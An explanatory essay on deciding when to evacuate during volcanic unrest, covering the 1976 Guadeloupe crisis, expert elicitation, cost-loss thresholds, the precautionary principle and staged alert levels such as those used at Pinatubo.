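Steam explosions alone could not show whether magma would follow. Every magmatic eruption of Montagne Pelée began with them, but those of 1792 and 1851–52 did not lead to one. Beauducel and Besson list four other volcanoes, including Mount St. Helens and Pinatubo, where magma erupted between 53 and 186 days after the first steam explosion. On the day of the evacuation, 38 days had passed since the first steam explosion at La Soufrière. Their list includes only volcanoes that went on to erupt magma, so it shows that magma could still erupt after 38 days without it, but not how likely that was.

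The dispute became personal at the end of August. Claude Allègre, a geochemist, had just become director of the IPG and therefore Tazieff's superior. Brousse, Tomblin and Feuillard had recommended the evacuation before Allègre arrived, but he defended it and Tazieff opposed it. On 30 August both men were on the summit when the volcano exploded and showered their party with rocks. Tazieff, speaking from the hospital, repeated that there was no immediate danger. In his official report in September, Allègre ruled out any optimistic reading of the evidence and judged major events likely within weeks or months. Tazieff accused him on the radio of intellectual terrorism, and that autumn the IPG removed Tazieff from his post.

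### How the glass disappeared

Two analyses of ash from the 30 August explosion conflicted, which shows how uncertain the glass finding was. De Vanssay reports that an analysis on the island found 87% magmatic glass. The Smithsonian Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption* reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, found no fresh glass and identified 95% of the ash as clay and other products of chemical alteration. Both results were reported during the crisis. By the end of September, the Smithsonian's bulletin had withdrawn its earlier reports of fresh glass.

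Feuillard and colleagues later explained that scientists had examined the samples hastily at the observatory and mistaken clumps of clay for glass. The ash did contain a little real glass, less than 10%, but they found similar material lying around the volcano. Hincks and colleagues trace it to pumice from the eruption of 1530, which the explosions had dug up.

The public learned late that the reports of glass in the ash were mistaken. According to several participants' notes, Allègre told the scientists on 19 September that there had been no true glass and that they had been wrong, and asked them to publish nothing without his permission. He informed the prefect the next day, but an official bulletin on 22 September still reported glass fragments in that morning's ash. At a press conference on 6 October, an IPG scientist mentioned that the ash now contained little glass, but de Vanssay writes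 that few people on the island understood what this meant.

### The return and the bill

Officials reopened the less exposed districts in stages during September and October. In mid-November a committee of eight scientists from five countries met in Paris under the American geophysicist Frank Press. It left both explanations open and endorsed the August evacuation, but found that a dangerous eruption had become unlikely. The government announced within hours of the committee's report that the last evacuees could go home on 1 December. The volcano exploded nine more times between January and March 1977, and some of these explosions were among the largest of the crisis. None of the 26 explosions during the crisis killed anyone.

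The evacuation cost about 60% of Guadeloupe's annual economic output, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015). Hincks and colleagues put the cost at US$342 million at the exchange rates of the time, or nearly $4,700 for each person evacuated. Neither figure includes uninsured belongings or the animals that people left in the fields.

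De Vanssay reports that many evacuated families slept in schools on the other half of the island. When term began, some 27,000 evacuated pupils needed places, so schools taught in half-day shifts. Five hundred craftsmen had no work, and farmers received uncultivated land that still had to be cleared of stones. In September some host towns cut off water and electricity to make evacuees leave. The town of Basse-Terre was already at risk of losing its banana port to Pointe-à-Pitre, and the evacuation strengthened the case for moving it. Many residents came to believe that officials had exaggerated the danger for political reasons. Beauducel and Besson still described regaining their trust as a priority for the observatory in 2008.

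### What the chances really were

Feuillard and colleagues concluded that the crisis was a "still-born" magmatic eruption. In their account, pressure rose in a magma chamber about 6 kilometers down, either because new magma entered it or because the magma already there was changing as it cooled. The pressure opened fractures, and hot gas rose through them and boiled the groundwater, which absorbed the energy. They argue that magma might have erupted if the chamber had supplied more energy. If their account is correct, Tazieff was right about what came out of the volcano, but something was also happening in the magma below, as his opponents believed.

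Feuillard and Allègre, two of the people who had to defend their conduct in 1976, helped write the paper, but it draws on evidence that neither could have adjusted to suit the argument, such as the upward movement of the earthquakes and changes in the magnetic field. Later studies of chlorine in the hot springs also point to magma at shallow depth. According to a competing explanation from 1992, minerals may have sealed in the underground water, so that heat built up until the rock broke, without any change in the magma chamber.

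Hincks and colleagues instead estimated how likely a magmatic eruption was on the evidence available at each date. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram that links hidden causes, such as rising magma, to visible signs, such as shallow earthquakes or glass in the ash. Each link has a probability attached, based on seven volcanologists' estimates of how often the sign would appear with and without the hidden cause. The network then applies Bayes' rule to all the signs together to produce forecasts for the next three months.

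| Date | Chance of a magmatic eruption | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| July 1975 to early July 1976 | Barely above normal, with an upper estimate below 1% | Steam explosion: upper estimate 7% |
| From 9 July 1976 | About 30% (median) | Steam explosion: about 10%; no eruption was the likeliest outcome |
| 13 August 1976 | Slightly lower | |
| 31 August 1976 | About 40% (mean) | No eruption: 50% (mean) |
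| December 1976 to March 1977 | Clearly lower, but still above the level before July | |

Hincks and colleagues stress the 40% figure, but it applies to a date two weeks after the evacuation and rests partly on the mistaken report of glass. A figure just under 30% is more relevant to the decision to evacuate. Feuillard and colleagues cite a similar rate from the region, where in 5 of 16 cases comparable volcanoes produced flows of hot ash at some point after an eruption had begun.

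None of these numbers is precise. The network put the chance of a steam explosion from 9 July at only 10%, yet one came about two weeks later and many others followed. Hincks and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate was low partly because their model left out the explosion that had just happened. The volcanologists also gave their estimates in 2007, knowing how the crisis had ended, and one of them had worked on Guadeloupe in 1976.

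### A reasonable decision with a disappointing outcome

Whether the chance of a magmatic eruption was 30% or Tomblin's one in eight, a false alarm was the most likely result of evacuating, so the quiet end of the crisis is weak evidence that the evacuation was a mistake. A critic would have to show that the prefect should have chosen differently given what he could know on 15 August. Hincks and colleagues find his choice rational and defensible. That seems right, because tens of thousands of people lived within reach of a nuée ardente and Tomblin had put the danger at one in eight before anyone reported glass.

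Officials and scientists did other things that are harder to defend by the same test. On 16 August the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. No evidence supported that figure, and it was bound to look foolish if the volcano stayed quiet. Keeping the town of Basse-Terre closed at night through October is also harder to defend, because the most alarming evidence had been discredited by 20 September. But the observatory recorded over 2,300 earthquakes in October, about 150 times the normal rate, so there was still reason for caution.

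Tazieff should be judged the same way. He was right about the glass, and no magma erupted. But someone who rules out eruptions that each have a 30% chance of happening will be right about seven times out of ten. Several of his reasons have since proved wrong, including the comparison with Montserrat. Hincks and colleagues consider the very definite views of 1976 hard to justify, and this applies to both camps.

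### Collecting expert judgments separately

Expert elicitation is a way to get a usable probability from people who disagree. It usually goes as follows.

1. A facilitator writes questions with a definite answer and a time limit. "Is the volcano dangerous?" will not do, but "Will magma reach the surface within three months?" will.
2. The experts look at the same evidence and discuss it.
3. Each expert then answers alone, so that nobody has to defer to a superior or defend a position in public. The answer is a range: a middle estimate, a low value that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.
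4. The facilitator combines the answers, giving each expert either the same weight or a weight based on a test.
5. The group looks at where the answers differ, discusses the reasons and answers again. The experts do not have to agree, and the spread of their answers goes to officials along with the combined figure.

The test in step 4 comes from the Classical Model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. Experts give ranges as answers to questions from their field, and the facilitator already knows the true answers. If an expert's ranges are well judged, about 18 of 20 should contain the true answer. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times is overconfident. The method scores experts on this accuracy and on how narrow their ranges are, because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. It multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and it gives no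 weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.

Suppose three experts put the chance of an eruption at 10%, 30% and 60%. With equal weights, the combined figure is 33%. If the test gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined figure is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 60, or 21%. The weights don't depend on fame or seniority, which would have mattered in Guadeloupe, where the dispute was between the head of an institute and his best-known subordinate.

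Hincks and colleagues weighted the seven experts equally because, with their different specialties, they were too few to weight by performance. Their exercise shows that elicitation does not always end a disagreement. Four of the experts thought shallow earthquakes were very likely even when magma was not rising, while the other three thought them much less likely. Three decades later, volcanologists still disagreed about how to interpret one of the main signs of 1976.

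The method had its first long trial on Montserrat, 60 kilometers from Guadeloupe, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began with steam explosions in July 1995 and erupted magma that November. Scientists there ran many elicitations in 1995 and 1996. Hincks and colleagues report that a well-focused one took about an hour, including the test questions, and that the results were ready within another hour, which is fast enough for a crisis like the one of August 1976. Later assessments covered the next six months, to give the authorities time to plan. In *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues used elicitation to forecast what the volcano might do after an eruption had stopped.

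Other observatories have taken up the practice. *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano* describes how probabilities elicited from experts informed the advice behind the alert level on St. Vincent. *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* reports that experts put the chance of an eruption within two weeks at 50% on 20 September 2017, 70% on 23 September and 60% on 2 October. The volcano did not erupt until late November, so officials who had expected an eruption by mid-October had to wait weeks longer. Three overlapping forecasts for one volcano are too few to show whether the experts were overconfident.

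Elicitation cannot correct an error that all the experts share. Averaging helps when some experts guess too high and others too low. Suppose seven experts would each put the chance of an eruption at 20% without fresh glass and at 50% with it, and all seven believe a mistaken report of glass. The combined figure is 50% whatever the weights, and the experts' agreement makes it look reliable. Good scores on the test questions would not help either, because the mistake is in the sample, not in the experts' reasoning.

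One partial remedy is to estimate how reliable the observation is, as Hincks and colleagues did by asking their experts how often an analyst would mistake old material for fresh glass. A better remedy is to have a second laboratory check the sample before so much depends on it. In 1976, the results from Los Alamos did not reach the scientists on Guadeloupe until 16 September, a month after the evacuation.

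## Setting the probability at which to act

Even if everyone on Guadeloupe had accepted Tomblin's estimate of a one-in-eight chance of a large eruption, the prefect would still have had to decide whether that was high enough to justify evacuating 73,000 people. He would have had to compare the harm an evacuation would do with the harm it might prevent.

### The cost-loss threshold

Weather forecasters have a simple method for this comparison. Let C be the cost of protective action, L the loss if a disaster strikes people who have not protected themselves, and p the probability of the disaster. An official who acts pays C whether or not the disaster comes. An official who waits pays L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or

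p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the cost-loss threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate it for Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's cry costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring the cry could cost $600. The threshold is 60/600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf even when he thinks there is only a 15% chance that a wolf is there.

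The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles, because the cost stays the same while the benefit halves. The probability and the cost also have to cover the same period. An official considering a three-month evacuation needs the probability of an eruption over the full three months.

### An evacuation in numbers

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose it costs $10,000 to move one person out of a town and support them until they can return. If the volcano erupts, anyone who stayed has a 30% chance of dying. The government is willing to spend $5 million to save a life. The loss from staying, if there is an eruption, is then 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million per person, and the threshold is

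10,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 0.67%, or about 0.7%

The size of the town doesn't affect the probability at which to act, because doubling the population doubles both the cost and the loss, but the other numbers affect it a great deal.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67% |
| Moving a person costs $20,000 | 1.3% |
| Those who stay have a 3% chance of dying | 6.7% |
| The government will spend $1 million per life | 3.3% |
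| The government will spend $10 million per life | 0.33% |
| A fifth of the people are still in town when the volcano erupts, but the cost is the same | 0.83% |

A threshold of 0.67% means one eruption in 150 evacuations. If a village of 1,000 people evacuates 150 times at $10 million each time, it spends $1.5 billion in all. The one eruption would have killed 300 people. Even with 149 false alarms, the village therefore spends $5 million for each life saved, which is what the government said it would pay.

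### Thresholds for Vesuvius and Auckland

Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, proposed this kind of calculation for volcanoes because, they wrote, a few individuals usually make the decision subjectively and with few numbers to help them. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, then expressed the threshold in terms of the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. The formula is

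threshold = (R ÷ V) ÷ E

where R is the average economic loss per evacuee, V is what society will pay to save a life, and E is the share of people who would die in an eruption without the evacuation but survive with it.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, estimated all three for Vesuvius. They put R at about €8,000 for three months away from home. They based V on an existing policy, under which the authorities offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 per person, to move away from the most dangerous zone. A long-term resident there had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied a value of €860,000 per life, and they took €800,000 as a minimum. They set E at 10%, because flows of hot gas and ash would cover 10–20% of the area and some residents would not have left in time. These estimates give a threshold of 10%.

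That is 15 times the threshold in the illustrative example, mainly because the share of people the evacuation would save is a third as large and the value per life is less than a fifth as large. The figure is also rough, because the 1% chance of death is based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years. If the true chance were 0.5%, the same offer would imply about €1.7 million per life, and the threshold would fall to about 5%. The offer also shows only what the government was prepared to pay, not what residents would have considered enough.

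The same reasoning can rule out an evacuation altogether. Only a very large eruption would threaten the outer zone around Vesuvius, and Marzocchi and Woo estimated that about one in ten of the volcano's major eruptions would be that large. Even if an eruption were certain, the chance that it would threaten the outer zone would be only about 10%. Evacuating the zone would make sense only if the order would save the lives of more than 10% of the people there, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely.

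At Campi Flegrei, nobody knows where the ground will open. Researchers therefore divided the area into squares a kilometer wide and estimated the chance that a hot flow would reach each one. They assumed a flow would kill everyone in any square it reached, so E is about 1 and the threshold falls to 1%.

Auckland, New Zealand, also sits on a field of many possible vents. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023) calculated four thresholds for evacuating the city, one for each pairing of two durations and two values of life. New Zealand's transport ministry uses the higher value, and the lower is 25 times the city's annual economic output per person.

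| Value per life | One-month evacuation | Three-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.28% | 0.83% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 0.68% | 2.05% |

These thresholds apply to the chance that an eruption hits a particular place, not the chance of an eruption somewhere in the city. At a 1% chance, an official would order an evacuation under three of them but not the fourth. All four rest on defensible inputs, so the formula narrows the range of thresholds, but officials still have to choose one.

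### Waiting for a better signal

The official often has a third option besides acting or doing nothing, which is to make cheap preparations and wait for more evidence.

Suppose a disaster has a 2% probability and would cause a loss of 10,000 units. Full action costs 100 units and prevents the loss, so the threshold for acting is 1% (100 divided by 10,000). Acting now is therefore better than doing nothing, which would lose 200 units on average. But the official can also spend 5 units on preparing, and take full action later if a second signal comes. That signal also appears in 5% of harmless cases.

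If the second signal catches 80% of disasters, the average cost of preparing and waiting has three parts:

- Preparation costs 5.
- The signal appears in 80% of the 2% of cases that are disasters and in 5% of the 98% that are harmless, or 6.5% of all cases. Full action in those cases costs 6.5 on average.
- The signal misses 20% of the disasters, or 0.4% of all cases. Those cost 40 on average.

The total is 51.5, about half the cost of acting now. If the second signal catches only 40% of disasters, full action costs 5.7 on average, but missed disasters cost 120. The total is 130.7, so the official should act at once. The two choices cost the same when the signal catches about 56% of disasters.

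The reason is that waiting helps only if the official can safely hold off when no signal comes. With the better signal, the chance of disaster when no signal comes is 0.43%, below the 1% threshold. With the worse one, it is still 1.3%, so the official should act even without the signal and gains nothing by waiting for it. False alarms matter much less here. If the better signal appeared in 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%, the expected loss from waiting would be 66.2, still well below 100.

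The second signal also has to come early enough for people to leave. If it precedes 80% of eruptions but comes too late in a third of those cases, it gives useful warning of only 53% of eruptions, and waiting for it is no longer the better choice.

Marzocchi and Woo apply a similar test when the probability of an eruption has reached the evacuation threshold but an official wants to wait for the next volcano bulletin. Waiting avoids an evacuation if the danger subsides, but leaves more people in the area if it grows. With a threshold of 10% and equal chances that the danger will rise or fall, they advise evacuating now if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of the population in the area when the volcano erupts. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, that would usually mean evacuating at once. Their formula assumes that the volcano will certainly erupt if the danger rises,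 which exaggerates the benefit of evacuating early.

A later model by Bebbington and Zitikis accounts for how long an evacuation lasts and how the danger changes during it. Papale's *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017) reports that, for the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, this model gave a threshold 13% lower than the simpler method did, which would have brought the evacuation forward by six days. In a real crisis, nobody would know how long remained before the eruption, so the best date to evacuate would be much less clear.

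According to *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, authorities can wait until volcanologists are quite sure of a dangerous eruption before ordering an evacuation if the population is small enough and the roads good enough to move everyone within hours. Improving a town's roads can therefore help it as much as improving eruption forecasts.

### Objections to the calculation

Many people object to weighing deaths against money. Wild and colleagues acknowledge that pricing a life is incompatible with Kantian ethics, which holds that no amount of money can express a person's worth. They also point out that any threshold above zero accepts some deaths. In one set of forecasts for their simulated Auckland crisis, the expected deaths outside the evacuation zone on the day before the eruption ranged from about 300 to 1,800, depending on how the zone was drawn.

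The same choice can be stated in people instead of money. If an evacuation costs $10,000 per person, being willing to spend $5 million to save a life means being willing to move 500 people to save one. The figures for Vesuvius imply moving 100 people, each away from home for three months, to save one. Someone who refuses to put a price on a life can still judge whether 100 is too few or too many.

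A harder objection is that the people who lose from an evacuation may not be the ones it protects. Auckland's port serves the whole country. If officials counted what the country would lose by closing it, the threshold for evacuating the area around it would rise, and people living there would have to face more danger than other Aucklanders before anyone moved them. Wild and colleagues avoid this by using averages for the whole city, which is fairer but leaves out that national loss. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that food rations or a living allowance would lower the threshold, because evacuees would lose less. Fairness is a better argument for compensation, because taxpayers would pay for the allowance and a calculation that counted everyone's losses would hardly change.

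The formula is also of little use when nobody knows how large the loss could be. If acting costs 100 and the loss could be anything from 1,000 to 1 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. An official then knows what to do only if the probability falls outside that range. If the loss has no limit, the threshold is zero and every warning sign justifies any action, however costly. This problem is worst for AI, where some researchers consider human extinction a possible loss.

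People who have been through false alarms may ignore the next warning, an effect that is easy to leave out when setting a threshold. Roulston and Smith modeled it by assuming that fewer people comply when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In the simplest version, 60% of people obey if the threshold is 60%, and 10% obey if it is 10%. If acting costs little compared with the loss and every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. With a more tolerant public and a cost of acting equal to 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of a 1% threshold cuts the average cost by more than half.

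That result depends on a relationship between thresholds and obedience that Roulston and Smith assumed and describe as poorly understood. It is also weaker when confident forecasts are rare, as they are for eruptions and earthquakes. If the public is also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts and hardly ever get one. The calculation should include trust, but this result is weak support for waiting until an eruption is more likely than not.

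Experts may disagree about the probability, but this matters less if all their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Tomblin's 12.5% for Guadeloupe and the later estimate of just under 30% are both above even the 10% threshold for Vesuvius, so an official using that threshold would not have had to choose between them. Tazieff's estimate of almost zero was below it, so his disagreement with the others did matter.

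When experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, minimizing the average loss means using the mean estimate. If the threshold is low, this gives the most worried expert great influence. If six experts put the chance of an eruption at zero and a seventh says 10%, the mean is 1.4%, twice the threshold in the illustrative example. The seventh expert may be the only one who has understood the danger, or may be wrong, and an official should find out which before moving a town because of that one estimate.

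### Why refusing to name a threshold doesn't avoid one

Defenders of the method reply that officials who decline to set a threshold still have one, because they act at some probabilities and not at others, but nobody can examine it.

Auckland's emergency plan calls for evacuating everyone within 5 kilometers of the area where a vent might open, but does not specify how certain scientists must be that the area includes the vent. Nobody had chosen a value of life, but Wild and colleagues calculated the value implied by the edge of the evacuation zone on one day of a simulated crisis. If the area had to include the vent with 95% probability, the implied value was about NZ$113 million per life, compared with NZ$3.3 million if 50% was enough.

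A yes-or-no warning also depends on an unstated threshold. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues one has assumed how much acting would burden the public and how many false alarms people will tolerate. A farmer with a herd to move may need a different threshold from a family with a car and relatives nearby, but both get the same warning.

This is a good answer to people who would rather not discuss the number. It does not show that any particular number is right, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Wild and colleagues say that decision-makers need to review their method before anyone uses it in a crisis. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on, so that people can debate it.

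### The precautionary principle

People often propose the precautionary principle as an alternative to weighing costs and losses. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require the supporters of an activity that might cause grave harm to show that it is safe before it goes ahead.

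The Rio version is compatible with a cost-loss threshold, because an official who evacuates at a 10% probability is acting without certainty, and "cost-effective" requires some comparison of costs. The principle adds that when nobody can give a credible probability, ignorance doesn't count as evidence of safety. It also draws attention to irreversible harm. People can go home after an unnecessary evacuation, but deaths from a late one are permanent. The stronger versions add a burden of proof, which matters when the people who profit from a risk also hold most of the information about it.

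The principle stops helping when acting is dangerous too. After the evacuation for the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, measles broke out in one of the evacuation centers. Moving patients out of a hospital can kill some of them. A rule against doing anything that might cause grave harm would forbid both evacuating and staying. An official would have to go back to calculating how likely and how bad each harm was. The same difficulty arises with Amodei's argument that a halt to AI development could hand the lead to authoritarian states, whether or not he is right.

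Another option is to set a maximum risk and ignore the cost of staying below it. Guidance on land use in New Zealand and Australia treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable. A fixed limit gives an answer where the precautionary principle does not, and it protects people whose rescue would be expensive. But someone still has to choose the limit. Wild and colleagues note that applying the 1 in 10,000 limit to evacuations would require larger zones than any of their four thresholds.

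### Who should set the threshold

The probability at which a government orders an evacuation is a political choice. It depends on whether moving 500 people to save one life is justified, or only 100, and on whether a port should count for more than a suburb. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about these questions, and those who will lose their homes or income have a claim to be heard. The forecast itself can be tested against events. If a volcanologist gives a 10% chance of eruption on 100 occasions and 50 eruptions follow, the forecasts were too low.

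Papale wants scientists to supply only probabilities and likewise leaves it to officials with a public mandate to decide which probability triggers which action. Experts can supply some technical inputs to the threshold, such as how many people a hot flow would kill or how much output a city would lose, without deciding how much a life is worth.

Scientists who are left to set the threshold also have their own reasons to wait. Marzocchi and Woo observe that a volcanologist who fears blame for a false alarm may consider a 5% chance too low to justify an evacuation, while a resident may find it intolerably high. A scientist who keeps quiet until the chance reaches 50% has set a threshold of 50% for everyone in the town. An official can likewise interfere with the scientists' estimate, by pressing for a lower one because an evacuation would be unpopular.

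Marzocchi and Woo recommend agreeing on the rules well before a crisis. Residents can then object to a threshold while there is still time to change it, and an inquiry after a false alarm can check whether officials followed the rules.

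## Dividing the response into stages

An official who has set a threshold for evacuating a town still has to decide what to do below it. Most warning systems divide the response into stages, starting less disruptive measures when the probability of disaster is low and more disruptive ones when it is higher.

The cost-loss formula shows why this makes sense. In the illustrative evacuation above, with an average loss of $1.5 million for each person who stayed, the threshold probability for evacuating was about 0.67%. Suppose that keeping buses on standby costs $50 per person and would prevent a tenth of the loss, or $150,000, because people could leave faster. The threshold for ordering the buses is then 50 ÷ 150,000, or about 0.03%, which is a twentieth of the threshold for evacuating.

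### The four American levels

Since 2006, all USGS volcano observatories have used the same four alert levels for dangers on the ground. The definitions here follow the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* and Fearnley's *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011).

| Level | Evidence | Example from Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background activity, no eruption | Mauna Loa before September 2015 |
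| Advisory | Unrest above the known background | Mauna Loa from September 2015, after months of extra earthquakes and swelling ground |
| Watch | Escalating unrest that makes an eruption more likely, or an eruption that poses limited hazards | Kīlauea in November 2022, while it was erupting |
| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | Mauna Loa when it erupted on 27 November 2022 |

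The scientist in charge of the observatory sets the level, usually after the staff reach a consensus. According to Fearnley and Beaven, the staff then telephone key agencies in a set order, explain the change and answer questions, and then email a written notice. They do this automatically at every change of level, including a reduction. The officials who take the call decide on evacuations and closures, because the American scale attaches no protective action to any level.

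The observatory can raise a volcano's alert level without predicting an eruption. When it raised Mauna Loa to Advisory in 2015, it explained that an eruption was neither imminent nor certain, as Big Island Now's *Volcano Watch* reported. The volcano did not erupt for another seven years. It was still at Advisory in November 2022, when Deligne (2022), a geologist at the observatory, explained the scale to the public. It erupted a few days later, and the observatory raised the level to Warning, skipping Watch.

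### The scale that Long Valley gave up

Some observatories had their own scales before 2006, and the one at Long Valley, a caldera in eastern California, came out of a bad experience with a hazard notice. Four earthquakes of magnitude 6 struck there in May 1980. Two years later, Fearnley recounts, officials and residents in the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes learned from the *Los Angeles Times* that USGS was about to issue a notice of potential volcanic hazards. When the agency issued it the next day, residents reacted with outrage and disbelief, as the town was trying to attract investors. In January 1983, during another swarm of earthquakes, heavy snow blocked the roads, and only one paved road led out of the caldera. The chairman of the county board had a second route cleared and later paved. Many residents resented the road as an admission that the volcano was dangerous, and he was voted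 out that summer.

By the end of the decade the town's new leaders wanted to know how seriously to take each burst of activity. In 1991 the scientists gave them a scale with written criteria and a set response for each level.

| Status | Activity | Expected about every | USGS response |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Weak unrest | Few weeks | Inform the chief scientist's staff, and local authorities if appropriate |
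| D | Moderate unrest | Weeks to months | Notify team leaders and state and forest agencies |
| C | Strong unrest | Months to years | Notify the state geologist and state emergency headquarters |
| B | Intense unrest | Years to decades | Alert the USGS director and start the emergency response |
| A | Eruption likely within hours to days | Decades to centuries | Issue a public hazard warning |

Activity that might recur every few weeks led only to phone calls, while the public warning was for activity that most residents would see once in a lifetime, if at all. The scale also fixed how long scientists had to wait before lowering each level. The levels were labeled with letters, and most people had no idea what "D" meant except that it seemed serious, so in 1997 the scientists switched to four colors, with shapes like the difficulty markings on ski slopes.

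USGS began designing a national volcano alert scale in 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government wanted common emergency procedures, and emergency managers near the Cascade volcanoes asked for the terms that the National Weather Service uses. The resulting scale has four levels, one of which, "Watch", can mean either that an eruption is expected or that a minor one is already under way. The designers considered a fifth level to separate the two, but rejected it partly because the weather service had no fifth term and partly because they did not want to resemble the government's five-color terrorism scale, which they regarded as ineffective.

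Aircraft got a separate color code, which the Alaska observatory had developed after ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 in December 1989. The crew restarted them only about a kilometer above the nearby mountains. When the observatory's head proposed four colors, a meeting of about 30 scientists expanded them into a six-by-six matrix, then returned to the original four. Aviation now has an international standard, but WOVO's *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* explains that none exists for dangers on the ground, because volcanoes, monitoring and the needs of the people nearby differ too much.

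Fearnley found benefits in the American standard. Staff can help at another observatory during a crisis without learning a new scale, and journalists and federal officials see the same terms everywhere. But the observatories lost the levels they had designed for their own volcanoes and users. The national scale does not cover sulfur dioxide from Kīlauea, so Hawaii needed a separate alert system for it. It also does not cover the carbon dioxide that killed more than 100 acres of forest near Mammoth Lakes.

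People also kept interpreting the standard terms through local experience. In Alaska, an orange code often means that a large ash cloud may be coming, so a pilot from there was worried to find Kīlauea at orange. He landed in Hawaii without difficulty and later learned that the volcano had been erupting the whole time, with very little ash.

Fearnley relies mainly on interviews with scientists and users, and she acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of whether warnings got better or worse after 2006. Much of the local knowledge also survived outside the scale, in telephone lists, meetings and response plans for particular volcanoes.

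### Do alert levels promise too much?

Papale has a more basic objection, which would apply to a well-designed local scale too. A scale divides the processes under a volcano into steps, although they don't advance that way. Scientists have to decide where one level ends and the next begins, using words such as "slight", "moderate" and "elevated". He argues that such a scale gives the impression that scientists can recognize which stage a volcano has reached and what will come next. The public leaflet of Io non rischio, an Italian safety campaign, gives this impression when it describes yellow, orange and red as growing stages of imbalance toward a possible eruption, but it also warns that nobody can predict with certainty when, how or where the next eruption will occur.

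The vague definitions also leave scientists open to blame. If officials close roads or move hospital patients because the level has risen, the scientist who raised it cannot point to a rule that required the change. Papale prefers probabilities, where scientists would only have to update a number. In a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, scientists produced daily estimates of the chance of an eruption within a week.

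Staff at the American observatories see alert levels differently. One manager told Fearnley and Beaven that a level is "the excuse to get into communications and dialogue" with busy people. Another scientist compared it to a flag that signals officials to pay attention and look at the latest reports. In this view a level doesn't have to contain much information, because officials get the details in the telephone call that follows.

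The interviews also support some of Papale's worries. Several users said observatories hold back alerts until they are more certain, because a change of level counts as a formal warning under federal law. A forest official recalled people debating the wording of a short statement in 2004 when he only needed to hear that something had changed. An informal call doesn't have the same legal weight, so scientists can make it earlier.

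Papale is right that an alert level alone is a poor forecast. In a worldwide record of 194 eruptions, alerts rose in suitable steps before only 10. He is less convincing when he assumes that officials would be unreasonable to act without a change of level. In September 2026, the Hawaiian observatory consulted the national park and the county about Kīlauea without changing the level.

He also makes exceptions for diverting aircraft around ash and evacuating a small village, which cost so little that a simple color code is enough. He would even accept levels for a large city if officials defined them. So the two sides disagree more about who should set the stages than about whether to have them.

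### Pinatubo in 1991

The best-known success for staged warnings came at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which had not erupted for about 500 years. Steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology, with help from the US Geological Survey, introduced a five-level alert scale on 13 May, and the authorities widened the evacuation zone as the danger grew.

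| Date | Alert level or event | Evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Steam explosions, no scale yet | 10 km |
| 13 May | Level 2: magma probably involved | 10 km |
| 5 June | Level 3: eruption possible within two weeks | 10 km |
| 7–9 June | Level 4: eruption possible within 24 hours; then level 5: eruption under way | 20 km |
| 12 June | First large explosions | 30 km |
| 15 June | Main eruption | 40 km |

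About 14,500 people left Clark Air Base, an American base near the volcano, on 10 June. Roughly 60,000 people had left the area within 30 kilometers of the volcano before the main eruption, which was one of the largest of the twentieth century. Several hundred people died, mostly when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon. The scientists later estimated that the evacuations saved at least 5,000 lives.

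The stages had two advantages over a single evacuation order. The people nearest the summit left while the evidence was still weak, when moving them was relatively cheap. Everyone else had several weeks to learn what the higher levels meant before having to act on them.

But the scale also suited Pinatubo, where unrest grew over ten weeks in roughly the order the scale assumed. Even so, the final extension of the evacuation radius, to 40 kilometers, came on the day of the main eruption, too late for an orderly evacuation. If a volcano had gone from steam to a major eruption in three days, most of the scale would have gone unused.

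### Years in the middle at Campi Flegrei

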